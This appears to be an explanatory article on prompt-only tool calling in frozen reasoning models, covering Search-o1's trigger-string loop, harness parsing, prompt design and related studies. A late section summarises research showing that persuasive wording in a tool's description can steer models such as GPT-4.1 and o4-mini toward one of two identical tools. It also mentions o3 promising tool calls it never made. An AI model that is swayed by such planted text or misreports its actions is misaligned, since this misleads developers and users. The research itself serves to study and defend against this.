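# Prompt-only tool calling in frozen reasoning models

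## What a frozen reasoning model is and what it means to call a tool

Prompt-only tool calling connects a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude, to outside software through written instructions. The software may be a search engine, a calculator, a code interpreter or a company's database. A developer describes the software in the text the model receives and specifies a format for requesting it. A separate program checks the model's output for requests in that format, runs the software when one appears, and adds the result to the text. The model is called frozen because it isn't trained for this task. Its weights, the numbers set by training, stay the same, and a developer can change only the model's input and the program around it.

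### Tokens, weights and prompts

A language model works on tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. Given a sequence of tokens, it computes a probability for each token that could come next. *Toolformer* (Schick, Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues, 2023), a paper on training a model to use tools, writes this as *p*(*z*ₙ₊₁ | *z*₁, …, *z*ₙ), the probability of token *z*ₙ₊₁ after the tokens *z*₁ to *z*ₙ. To produce text, a program picks a likely token, adds it to the end of the sequence and runs the model again, until it picks a token that marks the end of the text. The same process produces essays, proofs and requests to issue a refund.

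The probabilities depend on the weights and on the tokens so far, so what a model writes can be changed in two ways: fine-tuning, which changes the weights by further training on examples, and prompting, which changes the tokens. The prompt usually begins with a system prompt, which contains standing instructions that the developer places before the user's input.

Schick and colleagues used both methods in turn on GPT-J, a model with 6.7 billion weights. They first prompted it, using worked examples, to insert questions for a question-answering program into a text. In one example, a question about Joe Biden's birthplace came just before the word "Scranton". GPT-J then inserted its own questions into new texts. This is learning from the prompt, or in-context learning, and its effect lasts only while the examples stay in the input. Next, the team fine-tuned GPT-J on the insertions that made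 the following words easier to predict. After that, the model wrote requests without examples in its input.

### The reasoning trace

A reasoning model is a language model trained, largely by rewarding successful outputs (reinforcement learning), to write out its working before it answers. This working, called the reasoning trace, consists of ordinary tokens generated by the same next-token process as the answer. OpenAI says a trace usually runs from a few hundred to tens of thousands of tokens, and it advises developers who are starting out to reserve at least 25,000 for the trace and answer together. Even small questions produce some trace. In OpenAI's *Handling Function Calls with Reasoning Models* (2025), a worked example for programmers, o4-mini used 89 tokens to name the coldest of four recent Olympic host cities, and 64 of them were trace.

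The trace matters for tools because whatever the model writes there becomes input to what it writes next. In a survey of reasoning systems that act, Liu, Wei and colleagues (2026) put this in symbols. Let *h* be everything the model has received and written so far, *z* the next stretch of reasoning and *a* the action that follows, such as a tool request or a final answer. The probability of the pair is π(*z* | *h*) · π(*a* | *h*, *z*), where π is the model with weights θ. Training improves results by changing θ. In what the survey calls in-context reasoning, θ stays fixed and the system looks for a better *z*, for instance by trying several lines of thought and keeping the most promising. A developer with a frozen model can also change *h*, which includes instructions, examples and tool results.

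### Why a model cannot run anything itself

A model that has only its weights cannot handle some requests. Lambert's *Tool Use and Function Calling*, a chapter of a textbook on training language models, gives two examples. The first is asking who is president today. The model may not know, because its training data stop at some date, but one web search would provide the answer. The second is a request to move all the research papers in a downloads folder to a new directory and rename them by date. Better knowledge would not help with this request, because a model that only produces text cannot move a file.

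A tool is software that does a job on request. The harness is the program that carries requests and results between the model and the tool. Anthropic's *How tool use works* states, "The model never runs anything on its own." The model writes a structured request containing the tool's name and inputs. The harness reads the request, runs the tool and adds the output to the model's input, and the model continues from there.

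OpenAI's example with o4-mini shows each step. After the question about the coldest city, the programmer supplied a tool called get_city_uuid, with a one-line description and a city name as its only input, and asked for the internal ID of the lowest-temperature city. The response contained reasoning and a request to call get_city_uuid for London, but no answer. Ordinary code then looked up the tool's name in a table of functions, ran the matching function and sent back the string it returned. After receiving it, o4-mini wrote a sentence giving London's ID. A harder question, about every Olympic host of the past twenty years, led to eighteen requests one after another, nine for IDs and nine for news. The harness kept going until a response contained no request.

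The function behind get_city_uuid generated a random string each time, and o4-mini reported that string as London's ID. It could not tell that the ID was fake because models receive a tool's description and output but never its code, as Anthropic also notes.

If the harness does not recognise a request, no tool runs. Anthropic's *Thinking*, a guide to reasoning in its models, warns that Claude Opus 5 occasionally writes tool calls as plain text when its reasoning is switched off, so a harness waiting for a structured request finds none. OpenAI's *o3/o4-mini Function Calling Guide* describes a related fault in the 2025 model o3, which sometimes promised to call a tool in the background and then made no call. A reader could take the promise to mean that the tool was already running.

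The developer does not have to run the harness. For web search and a few other tools, Anthropic runs the loop on its own servers, where a program outside the model still executes the calls. The developer receives the finished answer with a record of the calls.

### From ReAct to tool calls inside the reasoning

Researchers had connected neural networks to programs and search engines for years before 2022, but current practice grew out of ReAct, a prompting method that Shunyu Yao and colleagues introduced that year. A ReAct prompt leads the model to alternate between reasoning and actions such as looking something up, so that each result can inform the next reasoning step. Liu and colleagues classify ReAct as an in-context method because the model's weights stay fixed.

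Two 2023 systems were instead trained to call tools. Toolformer was the GPT-J model described above, fine-tuned to use five tools, including a calculator and a calendar. Shishir Patil and colleagues trained Gorilla to write calls to 1,645 programming interfaces for machine-learning software.

Reasoning models reached the public in late 2024 with OpenAI's o1. Their long traces were a natural place for tool calls, since a model may need a fact or a sum that it cannot supply partway through a derivation. In early 2025, Search-o1 used instructions alone to get a frozen reasoning model to write search queries inside its trace. Developers soon trained models to do this. OpenAI's spring 2025 guide to o3 and o4-mini describes them as "trained to use tools natively within their chain of thought" (another name for the trace). Lambert calls o3 a substantial step-change in multi-step tool use. Native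 tool calling means calling tools in a format that the model's developer trained it to use.

By late 2026 this is normal. Anthropic's current models reason between tool calls automatically, reading each result before writing the next request. According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, models of that family can also keep reasoning or call other tools while a slow tool runs, although the developer's application still runs the tools.

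The companies now hide the full reasoning trace from outsiders. OpenAI bills for reasoning tokens but does not show them. Anthropic returns at most a summary, written by a different model, and an encrypted copy of the full reasoning that the developer must send back unaltered with each tool result. Google's *Thought signatures* likewise requires developers using Gemini 3 models to return the encrypted reasoning during tool calls or receive an error. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide*, developers using Claude Fable 5.2 also get an error if they write the opening of the model's answer or try to force it to call a tool.

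These restrictions limit prompt-only methods. Many of these methods depend on a trigger string, an agreed piece of text that the harness detects in the trace and treats as a request. In some, the harness inserts its own sentences into the trace. Both techniques need access to the raw tokens. Outside developers can prompt a closed model before its reasoning starts and between calls, but they cannot intervene during the reasoning. The full set of techniques works only on open-weight models, which anyone can download and run.

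### Two meanings of "without fine-tuning"

People use the phrase "tool calling without fine-tuning" for two different situations. In one, the model has had no training in tool use, so the prompt has to explain that tools exist, what a request looks like, when to write one and what to do with the result. ReAct's models were in this position, as was GPT-J at the start of the Toolformer work. In the other, the developer has already trained the model on many tool calls, and the prompt alone introduces a new tool or an unfamiliar format.

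The most important case in 2026 is a tool-trained model given a new tool. Anthropic reports that the vast majority of its tool traffic goes to tools that customers define themselves, and the model receives each of these as a description in its input. Even this case relies partly on training. According to OpenAI's general guide, *Function calling*, tool definitions go into the system message "in a syntax the model has been trained on", so the format is familiar to the model even when the tool is new.

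Tool calls seem to become less reliable the further a prompt departs from the model's training. Anthropic publishes fixed definitions for a handful of common tools, such as a command line and a file editor, and has trained Claude on thousands of successful runs with those exact definitions. The company says that Claude calls these tools more reliably, and recovers from errors better, than it does with customers' own tools that do the same thing. OpenAI similarly warns that if a developer describes tools to o3 or o4-mini in free prose instead of the standard format, the inputs the model writes may become less reliable, and the prompt may need more examples and more explicit rules. Neither company gives a figure for the loss, but the two accounts agree, and a vendor has little reason to invent a weakness in its own product.

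Lambert goes further and writes that tool use is a skill language models "need to be trained to have". That is too strong if taken literally, since ReAct got tool use through prompting and GPT-J wrote usable calls from a few examples. The claim is more accurate for dependable tool use. Schick and colleagues had to discard GPT-J's prompted calls that did not help predict the text, which suggests that a prompt can teach a model how to write a call more easily than when a call is worth making.

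Researchers still study models with no tool training. These models show most clearly what a prompt can do, because a good result cannot come from earlier training in the same format. They also provide a baseline for measuring what training adds. A tool-trained model given an unfamiliar format described in prose is partly in the same position as GPT-J before any tool training, so methods developed on models without tool training may also work on it.

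### Reasons for leaving the weights alone

Cost is usually the first reason developers choose prompting over fine-tuning. Fine-tuning for tools needs records of tool use, and Lambert notes that records written by people are expensive to collect, so most training sets now come from models. For tasks with many steps, the usual method is reinforcement learning, in which the model completes a whole task with live tools and receives a reward only at the end. Someone has to build the environment for these tasks and a way to score the outcome. A developer can write a prompt in an afternoon and test it immediately.

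Customers often have to use a model frozen because they cannot access its weights. The weights of GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, for example, stay on their owners' servers, and customers send text and get text back. A company may sell fine-tuning as a service, which OpenAI suggests considering for applications with very many tools or difficult tasks, but customers can fine-tune only the models the company makes available for it.

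Tools also change, as when a business renames a field, retires a database or adds a service. With a frozen model, the developer edits a description, whereas a fine-tuned model might need new training data. The Model Context Protocol, an open standard that Anthropic introduced in 2024, relies on models being able to use a tool from its description. The owner of a tool publishes its name, purpose and inputs in a common form, and any application can pass them to its model. With OpenAI's recent models, an application can leave out most descriptions at first and let the model search for the ones it needs during a conversation. That feature exists partly because descriptions count against the limit on the model's input. OpenAI also bills for them as input tokens, and its guide mentions fine-tuning as one way to shorten them for applications with many tools.

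## How a piece of text in the reasoning becomes a tool call

The harness has to detect a trigger string while the model is still reasoning. *Search-o1* (Li, Dong, et al., 2025) described a simple way to do this with a search engine. Later search systems, including some that train the model for the task, work in much the same way.

Li and colleagues worked mainly with QwQ-32B-Preview, an open-weight reasoning model from November 2024, and noticed that it often hedged. On 198 very hard science questions from the GPQA benchmark, its traces contained the word "perhaps" about 30 times each. Fetching web pages once, before the model started, only reduced this to about 26. The researchers concluded that the steps of a long derivation need different facts, which a single search at the start is unlikely to find. When the model could search from inside its trace, the count fell to about 16. This count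 is a crude measure of missing knowledge, though, since a model may also write "perhaps" while trying out an idea it knows plenty about.

### The Search-o1 loop

The method uses four strings, each in the format of `<|begin_search_query|>`. Two of them, called OPEN_QUERY and CLOSE_QUERY below, surround a query. The other two, called OPEN_RESULT and CLOSE_RESULT, surround a result. The prompt introduces the strings and gives the maximum number of searches.

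The model reasons as usual until it writes CLOSE_QUERY, which stops generation. The harness sends the text between the two query strings to a search engine (Bing, in the experiments). It then appends the result to the trace, between the two result strings, and runs the model again on the whole text. In Search-o1, the same model condenses the web pages in a separate run before the harness inserts anything.

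For a single question, the loop looks like this. END is the token with which the model finishes its text.

```
text = instructions + question
searches = 0

repeat at most MAX_TURNS times:
    text = text + model continues text,
                  stopping at CLOSE_QUERY or END

    if text does not end with CLOSE_QUERY:
        leave the loop          # finished, or out of tokens

    query = what lies between the last OPEN_QUERY
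            and the final CLOSE_QUERY

    if searches < MAX_SEARCHES:
        pages  = search(query)
        result = condense(pages, query, text)
        searches = searches + 1
    else:
        result = notice that the search limit is exceeded

    text = text + OPEN_RESULT + result + CLOSE_RESULT

return the final answer in text,
       or, if there is none, the answer from a run without search
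```

The paper's algorithm handles many questions at once. It keeps a set of unfinished traces, extends them in parallel until each reaches CLOSE_QUERY or END, runs the searches as a group, and starts another round. This uses the hardware well, but a trace that stops early has to wait for the slowest one in its batch.

The prompt and the released code set the limits. The example command in RUC-NLPIR's *Search-o1* code repository (2025) allows five searches and ten turns per question. The experiments also capped each output at 32,768 tokens. In one printed trace, the model was asked whether the Goo Goo Dolls and Echosmith formed in the same city. It searched five times, although the first two results (Buffalo, New York, and Chino, California) already pointed to "no". When it tried a sixth search, about connections between the bands, the harness inserted a notice that the limit had been exceeded.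 The model then wrote that it had reached its limit and correctly answered "no".

The last line of the pseudocode affects how to read Search-o1's published results. RUC-NLPIR notes that with retrieval the model often fails to give a final answer, and attributes this to its lack of training in using retrieved text. When this happens, the evaluation substitutes the model's answer to the same question without search. Some of the answers counted in Search-o1's scores were therefore produced without the search loop.

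Li and colleagues write the probability of a particular query as a product over its tokens. With *s* for the query, *sₜ* for its *t*-th token and *T* for its length, the formula is:

*P*(*s* | *I*, *q*, *R*) = ∏ₜ₌₁ᵀ *P*(*sₜ* | *s*₁, …, *sₜ*₋₁, *I*, *q*, *R*)

Here *I* is the instructions, *q* is the question, and *R* is the trace up to this search, including earlier queries and their results. The model generates the text between the query strings by ordinary next-token prediction. Because *R* appears in every factor, a second query can depend on what the first search returned. The product also explains why two runs on the same question may search for different things. If a query had four tokens, each with a probability of 0.9 (an invented figure), the model would write exactly that query about 66% of the time.

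The formula applies only after the model has begun a query. It doesn't cover the earlier choice between continuing the sentence and writing OPEN_QUERY, and getting a frozen model to open a query is harder than getting it to complete one.

### A chemistry question, step by step

In one of the paper's printed traces, the model answers a GPQA question about a chain of three reactions that starts from trans-cinnamaldehyde. It must give the number of carbon atoms in the final product, choosing from 10, 11, 12 and 14.

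The model writes that the first reagent, methylmagnesium bromide, should add a methyl group to the aldehyde. To check, it searches for "reaction of grignard reagent with aldehyde". The inserted result confirms that the reaction adds one carbon, which raises the count from nine to ten. The result also contains the incorrect statement that the later steps add no carbon, so the final product has ten. The model uses ten only for the first product and works through the remaining steps. Later, it searches again to check whether it has the right starting molecule.

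| Moment | Newest text in the sequence | Who added it |
|---|---|---|
| Generation stops | "Let me confirm its structure." Then OPEN_QUERY, "structure of trans-cinnamaldehyde", CLOSE_QUERY | The model |
| The harness has inserted the result | OPEN_RESULT, a short passage giving the formula C₉H₈O and a count of nine carbon atoms, CLOSE_RESULT | The harness |
| The model has resumed | "Yes, confirmed: trans-cinnamaldehyde has 9 carbon atoms." | The model |

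The model then adds one carbon for the methyl group and another for the last step, in which the reagent forms a three-membered ring. It gets eleven, which is correct.

The sentence in the last row reads like a reply to the inserted passage, but the model produced it by ordinary next-token prediction. The passage is now part of the text, and agreeing with it is a likely continuation. The second search contributed less than it seems to, because the first result had already given nine as the carbon count for trans-cinnamaldehyde. It is encouraging that the model did not copy the wrong total from the first result, but Li and colleagues chose this trace for print, and one success is little evidence of how often a model would resist such an error.

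### Trigger strings and reserved tokens

Search-o1's strings look like reserved tokens because they contain angle brackets and vertical bars. A reserved token takes up a single entry in a model's vocabulary, and the model learns its use in training. END is a real reserved token. Li and colleagues call their own strings "special symbols", but the model learns about them only from the prompt. The same method also worked on two other open-weight models, Sky-T1-32B-Preview and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B.

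A tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, treats such a string as ordinary text. The exact cuts vary, but a typical tokenizer would split OPEN_QUERY into roughly seven pieces: a less-than sign, a vertical bar, "begin", "_search", "_query", another vertical bar and a greater-than sign. All of these pieces are common in computer code, so they have appeared many times in the model's training data. The method works without further training because the model only has to copy these familiar pieces from its prompt to make a call. If a developer added the whole string to the vocabulary as a new entry, the weights for that entry would be arbitrary, and the model would have no learned tendency to produce it until someone trained it to.

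Because of this copying, whether the model makes a call depends mostly on whether it writes the first piece of the string. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the first piece has a probability of 0.001 at some point in the trace, and each of the six later pieces has a probability of 0.99 once the earlier ones are in place. The whole string then has a probability of about 0.00094. A model that has written the first two or three pieces will almost always finish the string, but if it never writes the first piece, it never searches, however good its queries would have been. A reserved token involves only one choice, and training has directly adjusted its probability.

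The two kinds of marker need different stop conditions. vLLM, a widely used program for running open-weight models, can stop at either a string of characters or a token's ID, which is its number in the vocabulary. It also reports which string or ID ended the generation, according to an answer to the vLLM forum question *How can I determine which specific stop token triggered the termination?* A harness can use that report to tell a search request from a finished answer.

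A reserved token can be detected by its ID, but a trigger string has to be matched by its characters. Another forum answer, to *How to custom end token in vllm serve cli?*, includes the advice to convert a stopping string to its token ID if needed. That works for a string that forms one token, but a string of seven tokens has seven IDs, and vLLM stops at any ID on its list. Generation would stop at the first stray greater-than sign, which might come within a few lines in a mathematical trace.

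Matching characters can also fail. Many tokenizers have a single token for a greater-than sign followed by a line break. If the model ends CLOSE_QUERY with that token, the text ends in a line break, and a harness that tests whether the text ends exactly with CLOSE_QUERY will miss the call. Stripping trailing white space first is safer. If the marker is a reserved token, software that turns tokens back into readable text often drops it, and a harness that searches that text won't find it.

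According to Lambert, models with native tool calling usually write the call inside special formatting tokens. They differ from Search-o1 mostly in how calls and results are recorded. Lambert's sample loop keeps a list of messages and returns each result in its own message, with the ID of the call it answers, whereas Search-o1 keeps one running text and inserts the results into the middle of the model's reasoning.

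Companies that serve open-weight models now supply the parsing as a product. NVIDIA's *Tool Calling & Reasoning Parsing* describes Dynamo, a serving system that finds the tool-call markup in a model's raw output and turns it into structured requests. Dynamo has its own parsers for particular models. NVIDIA says it wrote them partly because the parsers in popular serving programs behave in subtly different ways. So even with a trained format, the same model output may produce different calls in different serving programs. A developer who invents a trigger string also has to write the parser, but knows how that parser behaves.

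### Why the harness has to stop the model

Without a stop after CLOSE_QUERY, the model would keep writing, because next-token generation has no step that waits for outside input. The prompt describes a result between two more strings after each query, so the model would most likely write OPEN_RESULT and a plausible passage of search results, then reason from that made-up passage.

A model can write something close to a tool call even when it has no tool. In one of Li and colleagues' examples of QwQ hedging, the model expresses doubt about a term from genetics and writes, "Let me look up epistasis quickly." The next words are "Epistasis is", as though it had just consulted a reference book. Human writing often describes people looking things up and reporting what they found, and a language model can reproduce that pattern without looking anything up.

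The model also has no good way to detect an invented result afterwards. Its input is a sequence of tokens, with no record of whether the model or the harness added each one, so a made-up passage between OPEN_RESULT and CLOSE_RESULT is the same kind of input as a real one. In the chemistry trace, the model would probably have "confirmed" an invented formula just as readily.

The harness can distinguish the text it inserted from the text the model wrote, so it can guard against invented results. Stopping at CLOSE_QUERY covers the usual case, but not a model that writes OPEN_RESULT without first writing a query, or one that omits CLOSE_QUERY and continues into an invented result. The published algorithm stops only at CLOSE_QUERY and END, so in both cases the invented passage would stay in the trace. Adding OPEN_RESULT to the stopping strings catches both cases, because only the harness should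 write it. The harness can then delete the string and let the model continue, or send back a message that no search has taken place.

Models trained to use tools have an advantage here. Lambert notes that developers typically train a model to predict tool calls but not the tools' outputs. A frozen model with no tool training hasn't learned to write the call and leave the output to the tool, so the harness has to enforce this.

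### When the model only mentions the string

A harness that matches characters cannot distinguish a request from a quotation. Confusion is most likely when a reasoning model restates its instructions before starting work, as these models often do. The Search-o1 prompt shows how to search by placing "your query here" between the two strings that mark a query. If the model copies that line into its trace, the harness will stop it, search the web for "your query here" and insert the results. This uses up one of the model's five searches and puts an irrelevant passage in the middle of its reasoning.

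Because of the same line, the pseudocode has to look for the *last* OPEN_QUERY. The text that the harness keeps begins with the instructions, so it already contains complete pairs of query strings before the model writes anything. A harness that took the first pair would search for "your query here" every time. And if the model mentioned OPEN_QUERY without a closing string and made a real call a page later, a harness that read from the earlier mention would send the whole page in between as the query.

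Retrieved pages can also contain the strings, for example if the model searches for material about Search-o1. This does no harm as long as the harness checks only what the model has newly written. After an insertion, the text ends with CLOSE_RESULT, so the test in the algorithm doesn't fire.

Reserved tokens largely prevent quoted markers from being mistaken for real calls. Software can encode a user's text or a web page so that a typed-out marker becomes ordinary tokens, while a real call uses the single reserved token. The two look the same on screen but have different token IDs. A prompt-only marker is made of ordinary tokens in both cases, so software can't separate them this way. A developer can lower the risk by choosing a string that is unlikely to appear by accident, describing the format in the prompt without printing a complete pair of markers, or ignoring queries identical to the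 placeholder. Without a complete pair, however, the model has no exact example to copy.

### How small chances add up over a long trace

A reasoning trace gives the model many opportunities to start a call, and this changes what a small probability means. As an illustration, suppose the model could begin a call at any of *n* sentence boundaries, and that it does so with the same probability *p* each time, independently of the others. The chance that it makes no call at all is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, so the chance of at least one is

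1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

If the chance of a tool call at each sentence boundary is *p* = 0.001, independent of the other boundaries, a trace with *n* = 200 boundaries has about an 18% chance of containing at least one call. The chance would be about 2% for a short answer of 20 sentences and 63% for a trace of 1,000. Reaching 90% with 200 boundaries would require a *p* of a little over 1%. So a prompt change that looks negligible at any single boundary, such as one that raises *p* from 0.001 to 0.01, would raise the trigger rate (the share of problems with at least one call) from 18% to 87%.

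The same arithmetic applies to accidental tool calls. If the model quoted the trigger string with probability 0.001 per sentence, roughly one long trace in six would contain an unintended search.

Real traces don't meet the assumptions. A model is more likely to search where it is unsure than in the middle of a multiplication, and some problems give it no reason to search at all. Differences between problems can lower the trigger rate considerably. If one problem in ten has *p* = 0.01 at every boundary and the other nine have *p* = 0, the average is still 0.001, but the trigger rate drops from 18% to about 9% because all the calls fall on a tenth of the problems.

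## What the instructions and examples in the prompt must contain

When a model's weights are fixed, whether and how it calls a tool depends largely on the prompt. The prompt has to convey what the tool does, how to write a request and when a request is worth making. Descriptions, rules and worked examples each do part of this. Researchers have run controlled tests on descriptions, but advice about when to call a tool comes mostly from AI companies, which rarely publish figures.

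### The Search-o1 prompt, part by part

Li and colleagues got QwQ to search with fewer than 200 words of instructions. The table goes through these instructions in order. The trigger strings keep their earlier names, such as OPEN_QUERY. The last column gives the likely purpose of each part, inferred from how the harness works.

| Part | Content | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Role | The model is a reasoning assistant that can search the web to answer accurately | Lets the model know that a search tool exists |
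| Call format | To search, write OPEN_QUERY, "your query here", CLOSE_QUERY | Supplies the exact characters that the harness looks for |
| Result format | The system reads relevant pages and returns useful information between OPEN_RESULT and CLOSE_RESULT | Prepares the model for text it did not write |
| Limit | The model may search repeatedly, up to a stated maximum | Permits more than one search and caps the cost |
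| Return to work | Once it has the information it needs, the model should continue reasoning | Discourages the model from stopping after a result |
| Example | A question, a thought about needing to look something up, a query, a result, more reasoning | Shows the order of events |
| Reminder | The query strings again, and the instruction to continue reasoning | Repeats the format just before the task |

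The prompt has no rule about when to search. The closest thing is a line in the example, where the imagined assistant thinks "I might need to look up details about" something and then writes a query. QwQ's first search in the chemistry trace follows the same pattern. But QwQ also wrote about looking things up when it had no search tool, so the example may only have taught it which strings to use for an existing habit.

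A model's habit of searching is only a rough guide to when a search will help. In a printed trace on a competition mathematics problem, the model searched for a formula for the tangent of a multiple angle and got a recursive one that would have taken about two thousand steps to apply. It set the formula aside and found the answer from a pattern in small cases.

Some later prompts include a condition for calling a tool. In *In-Context Reinforcement Learning for Tool Use in Large Language Models*, Ye, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tell the model that it can call a search engine "if you find you lack some knowledge" and require it to reason again whenever it gets new information.

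Li and colleagues put their instructions in the user's message and left the system prompt unchanged. They followed these instructions with a short task instruction, such as a request to put the final answer in a box, and then the question. For non-reasoning models, such as Llama 3.3 70B, they added a sentence asking the model to think step by step.

They also wrote a prompt for a comparison system in which the model sees a list of search results, with titles, addresses and snippets, and can ask to open particular pages. Adding the ability to open pages required two strings for a page request, two more for the page text, a second limit, a longer example and another line in the reminder. A prompt written this way grows quickly with the number of tools, and the model has to learn each new format from the prompt alone.

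### The same tool as a JSON schema

An application that uses native tool calling describes each tool in a fixed form instead. In Anthropic's version, a definition has a name, a description and an input schema. The schema uses JSON Schema, a standard notation for listing the inputs a program accepts and the type of each. Search-o1's tool might look like this:

```
{
  "name": "web_search",
  "description": "Searches the web and returns a short summary
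      of the relevant pages. Use it when the answer depends on
      a fact you are unsure of.",
  "input_schema": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "query": {
        "type": "string",
        "description": "Search terms, e.g. structure of
            trans-cinnamaldehyde"
      }
    },
    "required": ["query"]
  }
}
```

The tool definition omits most of what the Search-o1 prompt contains. It has no trigger strings, result format or closing reminder, because the model learned those conventions in training. OpenAI's *GPT-4.1 Prompting Guide* (2025) recommends passing tools only through the dedicated field in a request, because GPT-4.1 had more training than its predecessors on tools supplied that way. The schema describes the inputs of a single call, so the developer has to state any call limit elsewhere or let the harness enforce it.

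The remaining parts have to be good because they contain everything the model knows about this tool. Anthropic's *Choosing a model* compares two definitions of a tool called get_stock_price. The poor one describes the tool in one short sentence and lists an input called "ticker" without explaining it. The good one covers what the tool does, when to use it, what it returns and what it leaves out, and explains the ticker with an example, AAPL for Apple. Both are valid JSON Schema and would run, but only the good one makes it clear that the tool won't help with other questions about the company.

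The schema can also carry instructions. Anthropic's *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* (2026) describes a to-do list tool in Claude Code, the company's programming agent. Its status field accepts only "pending", "in_progress" or "completed". These values suggest how to keep the list up to date, and the tool also includes an instruction to keep only one item in progress at a time.

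### How much the description matters

In *Tool Documentation Enables Zero-Shot Tool-Usage with Large Language Models* (2023), Hsieh, Chen and colleagues tested whether a model needs worked examples if it has the tool's manual. They renamed 200 commands from Google's cloud software so that the models could not rely on having seen them in training. A command beginning "gcloud compute create", for example, became "llmvm compute make". Each of 50 questions needed at least two commands. The team scored the answers by F1, which ranges from 0 to 1 and falls when a model writes wrong commands or leaves out right ones.

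| Contents of the prompt | text-davinci-002 | gpt-3.5-turbo |
|---|---|---|
| Neither documentation nor examples | 0.02 | 0.13 |
| Examples only (best result) | 0.05 | 0.19 |
| Documentation only | 0.37 | 0.45 |
| Documentation and examples | 0.35 on average | 0.42 to 0.44 |

Examples did little without documentation because a few of them cannot cover 200 commands. In one published case, the model needed an uncommon option, --port. Given only examples, it wrote -P, which a familiar Linux command uses for the same purpose. Given the documentation, it wrote --port. The score dropped from 0.45 to 0.44 when the prompt had both, but this is weak evidence that examples hurt, since 50 questions are too few to distinguish those scores. Even the best score is poor by current standards, and both models are long obsolete.

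The gain from documentation also depended on how easily the model could guess what the tools did. On ScienceQA, a set of school science questions with seven tools, documentation raised accuracy only from 78.3% to 79.9%. On NLVRv2, the model had to check a statement about two photographs by combining 20 image-processing modules. Documentation raised accuracy there from zero to 63.4%, because the model could hardly write a working program for modules it knew nothing about.

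Describing a tool in the prompt does not guarantee that a weak model will benefit from it, even if the model can write correct calls. In *Self-Training Large Language Models for Tool-Use Without Demonstrations* (2025), Llama 3 models received instructions for several tools but no examples. They could produce correct calls, including a calculator call that led to the right answer, but they scored worse overall when allowed to use tools, whether they made one call or several. Ye and colleagues got a more mixed result when they ran the Search-o1 method on Qwen2.5-7B, a small model without reasoning training. Its average over five sets of factual questions rose from 19.8% to 23.2%, but its score on one of them, 2Wiki, fell from 25.0% to 17.6%.

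When several tools can do the same job, the wording of their descriptions affects which one the model picks. Faghih, Wang and colleagues (2025) measured this in *Gaming Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs*, using 258 test cases from the Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard, a standard benchmark. Each case had a user's request and one suitable tool. They added a second tool with the same inputs and almost the same name, edited only its description, and counted how often the model called each tool correctly.

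The order of the tools affected which one the models used. When both descriptions were identical, GPT-4.1 correctly used the first tool in 80.2% of cases and the second in 13.6%. Qwen2.5-7B never used the second. Every case was therefore run in both orders, for a total of 516 tests.

The most effective single edit was one sentence calling the tool "the most effective function for this purpose" and adding that the model should call it whenever possible. GPT-4.1 then used the edited tool in 78.3% of cases and the original in 10.5%, a ratio of about 7.5 to 1. For Qwen2.5-7B the ratio was 7.8 to 1. Either half of the sentence had a smaller effect by itself. Some milder claims also worked, though not on every model:

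| Edit to the description | GPT-4.1 | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| "Most effective" and "called whenever possible" | 7.5 : 1 | 7.8 : 1 |
| "Most effective" only | 4.4 : 1 | 3.2 : 1 |
| "Actively maintained" | 4.3 : 1 | 1.8 : 1 |
| A usage example | 1.1 : 1 | 1.6 : 1 |
| "Trusted by OpenAI" | 1.3 : 1 | 1.1 : 1 |
| Several edits combined | 12.2 : 1 | 11.2 : 1 |

The edits moved calls from one tool to its twin but did not make the models more accurate. GPT-4.1 made a correct call with at least one of the two tools in 78.9% of cases with the strongest sentence, compared with 81.0% when the descriptions were identical.

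The team then tested ten models. OpenAI's o4-mini, the only one built for reasoning, was also the most susceptible. It used the tool with the assertive sentence in 87.2% of cases and the unedited one in none. Faghih and colleagues suggest that reasoning may amplify such preferences, but one model isn't enough to establish that, and o4-mini differs from the others in many ways besides its reasoning. Combining the edits reduced the effect. When the assertive sentence appeared with a longer description, popularity claims and a usage example, o4-mini used the edited tool in 45.4% of cases and the original in 37.8%. Developers who add more persuasive text may therefore weaken the effect of the assertive sentence.

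The test is deliberately artificial because the two tools are identical, which gives a model no sensible reason to prefer one. Large differences in what tools do would probably outweigh a sentence of praise, but near-duplicates are common in practice. Many companies publish tools through the Model Context Protocol, and each writes its own descriptions, so a seller can get more calls through more flattering wording. Faghih and colleagues would rather give models a record of how a tool has performed in past use. Until such records exist, a developer who connects outside tools can rewrite the descriptions in a neutral tone and check whether the model's choices change when the list is reordered.

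Every request in these tests needed a tool, so the results don't show whether the same sentence would make a model call a tool when it could answer without one. The companies' experience with emphatic instructions suggests it can.

### Rules for when to call

In 2025, developers often used forceful wording to try to get models to call tools more often. OpenAI's guide to GPT-4.1 recommended starting an agent's prompt with three reminders, one of which began "You MUST plan extensively before each function call". OpenAI found that together, the reminders turned a chatbot-like model into a much more "eager" agent.

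The same style caused trouble on later models. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported that the company behind the code editor Cursor found that its old prompts triggered too many tool calls in GPT-5. Removing the instructions to be extra thorough improved the model's decisions. Anthropic's *Prompting best practices* has similar advice for Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6. Prompts that developers wrote to make earlier models use tools more could make these two use them too much, and Anthropic's remedy is to soften the language:

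| Older wording | Suggested replacement |
|---|---|
| "CRITICAL: You MUST use this tool when..." | "Use this tool when..." |
| "Default to using [tool]" | "Use [tool] when it would enhance your understanding of the problem" |
| "If in doubt, use [tool]" | Remove it |

The replacement instructions still state when to call the tool, but without the emphasis. A plausible explanation is that developers exaggerated the instruction because earlier models gave it too little weight, and a model that follows instructions more closely interprets the exaggeration literally. "If in doubt" is an especially broad condition for a reasoning model, because its trace often expresses doubt whether or not it lacks a fact.

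Anthropic cautions that when advice of this kind names a model, developers should treat it as measured on that model and test it before applying it to another. The caution is justified, because a 2026 model has the opposite fault. According to Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5.1*, that model is more likely than its predecessor to answer from memory at low effort, a setting that reduces how much it thinks. Raising the effort for the affected questions is sometimes the simplest fix. Otherwise, Anthropic suggests a system prompt rule that tells the model to search before answering if a question centres on a name that it doesn't confidently recognise, or that it knows from a field that changes within months. At least one query should include the name exactly as the user wrote it.

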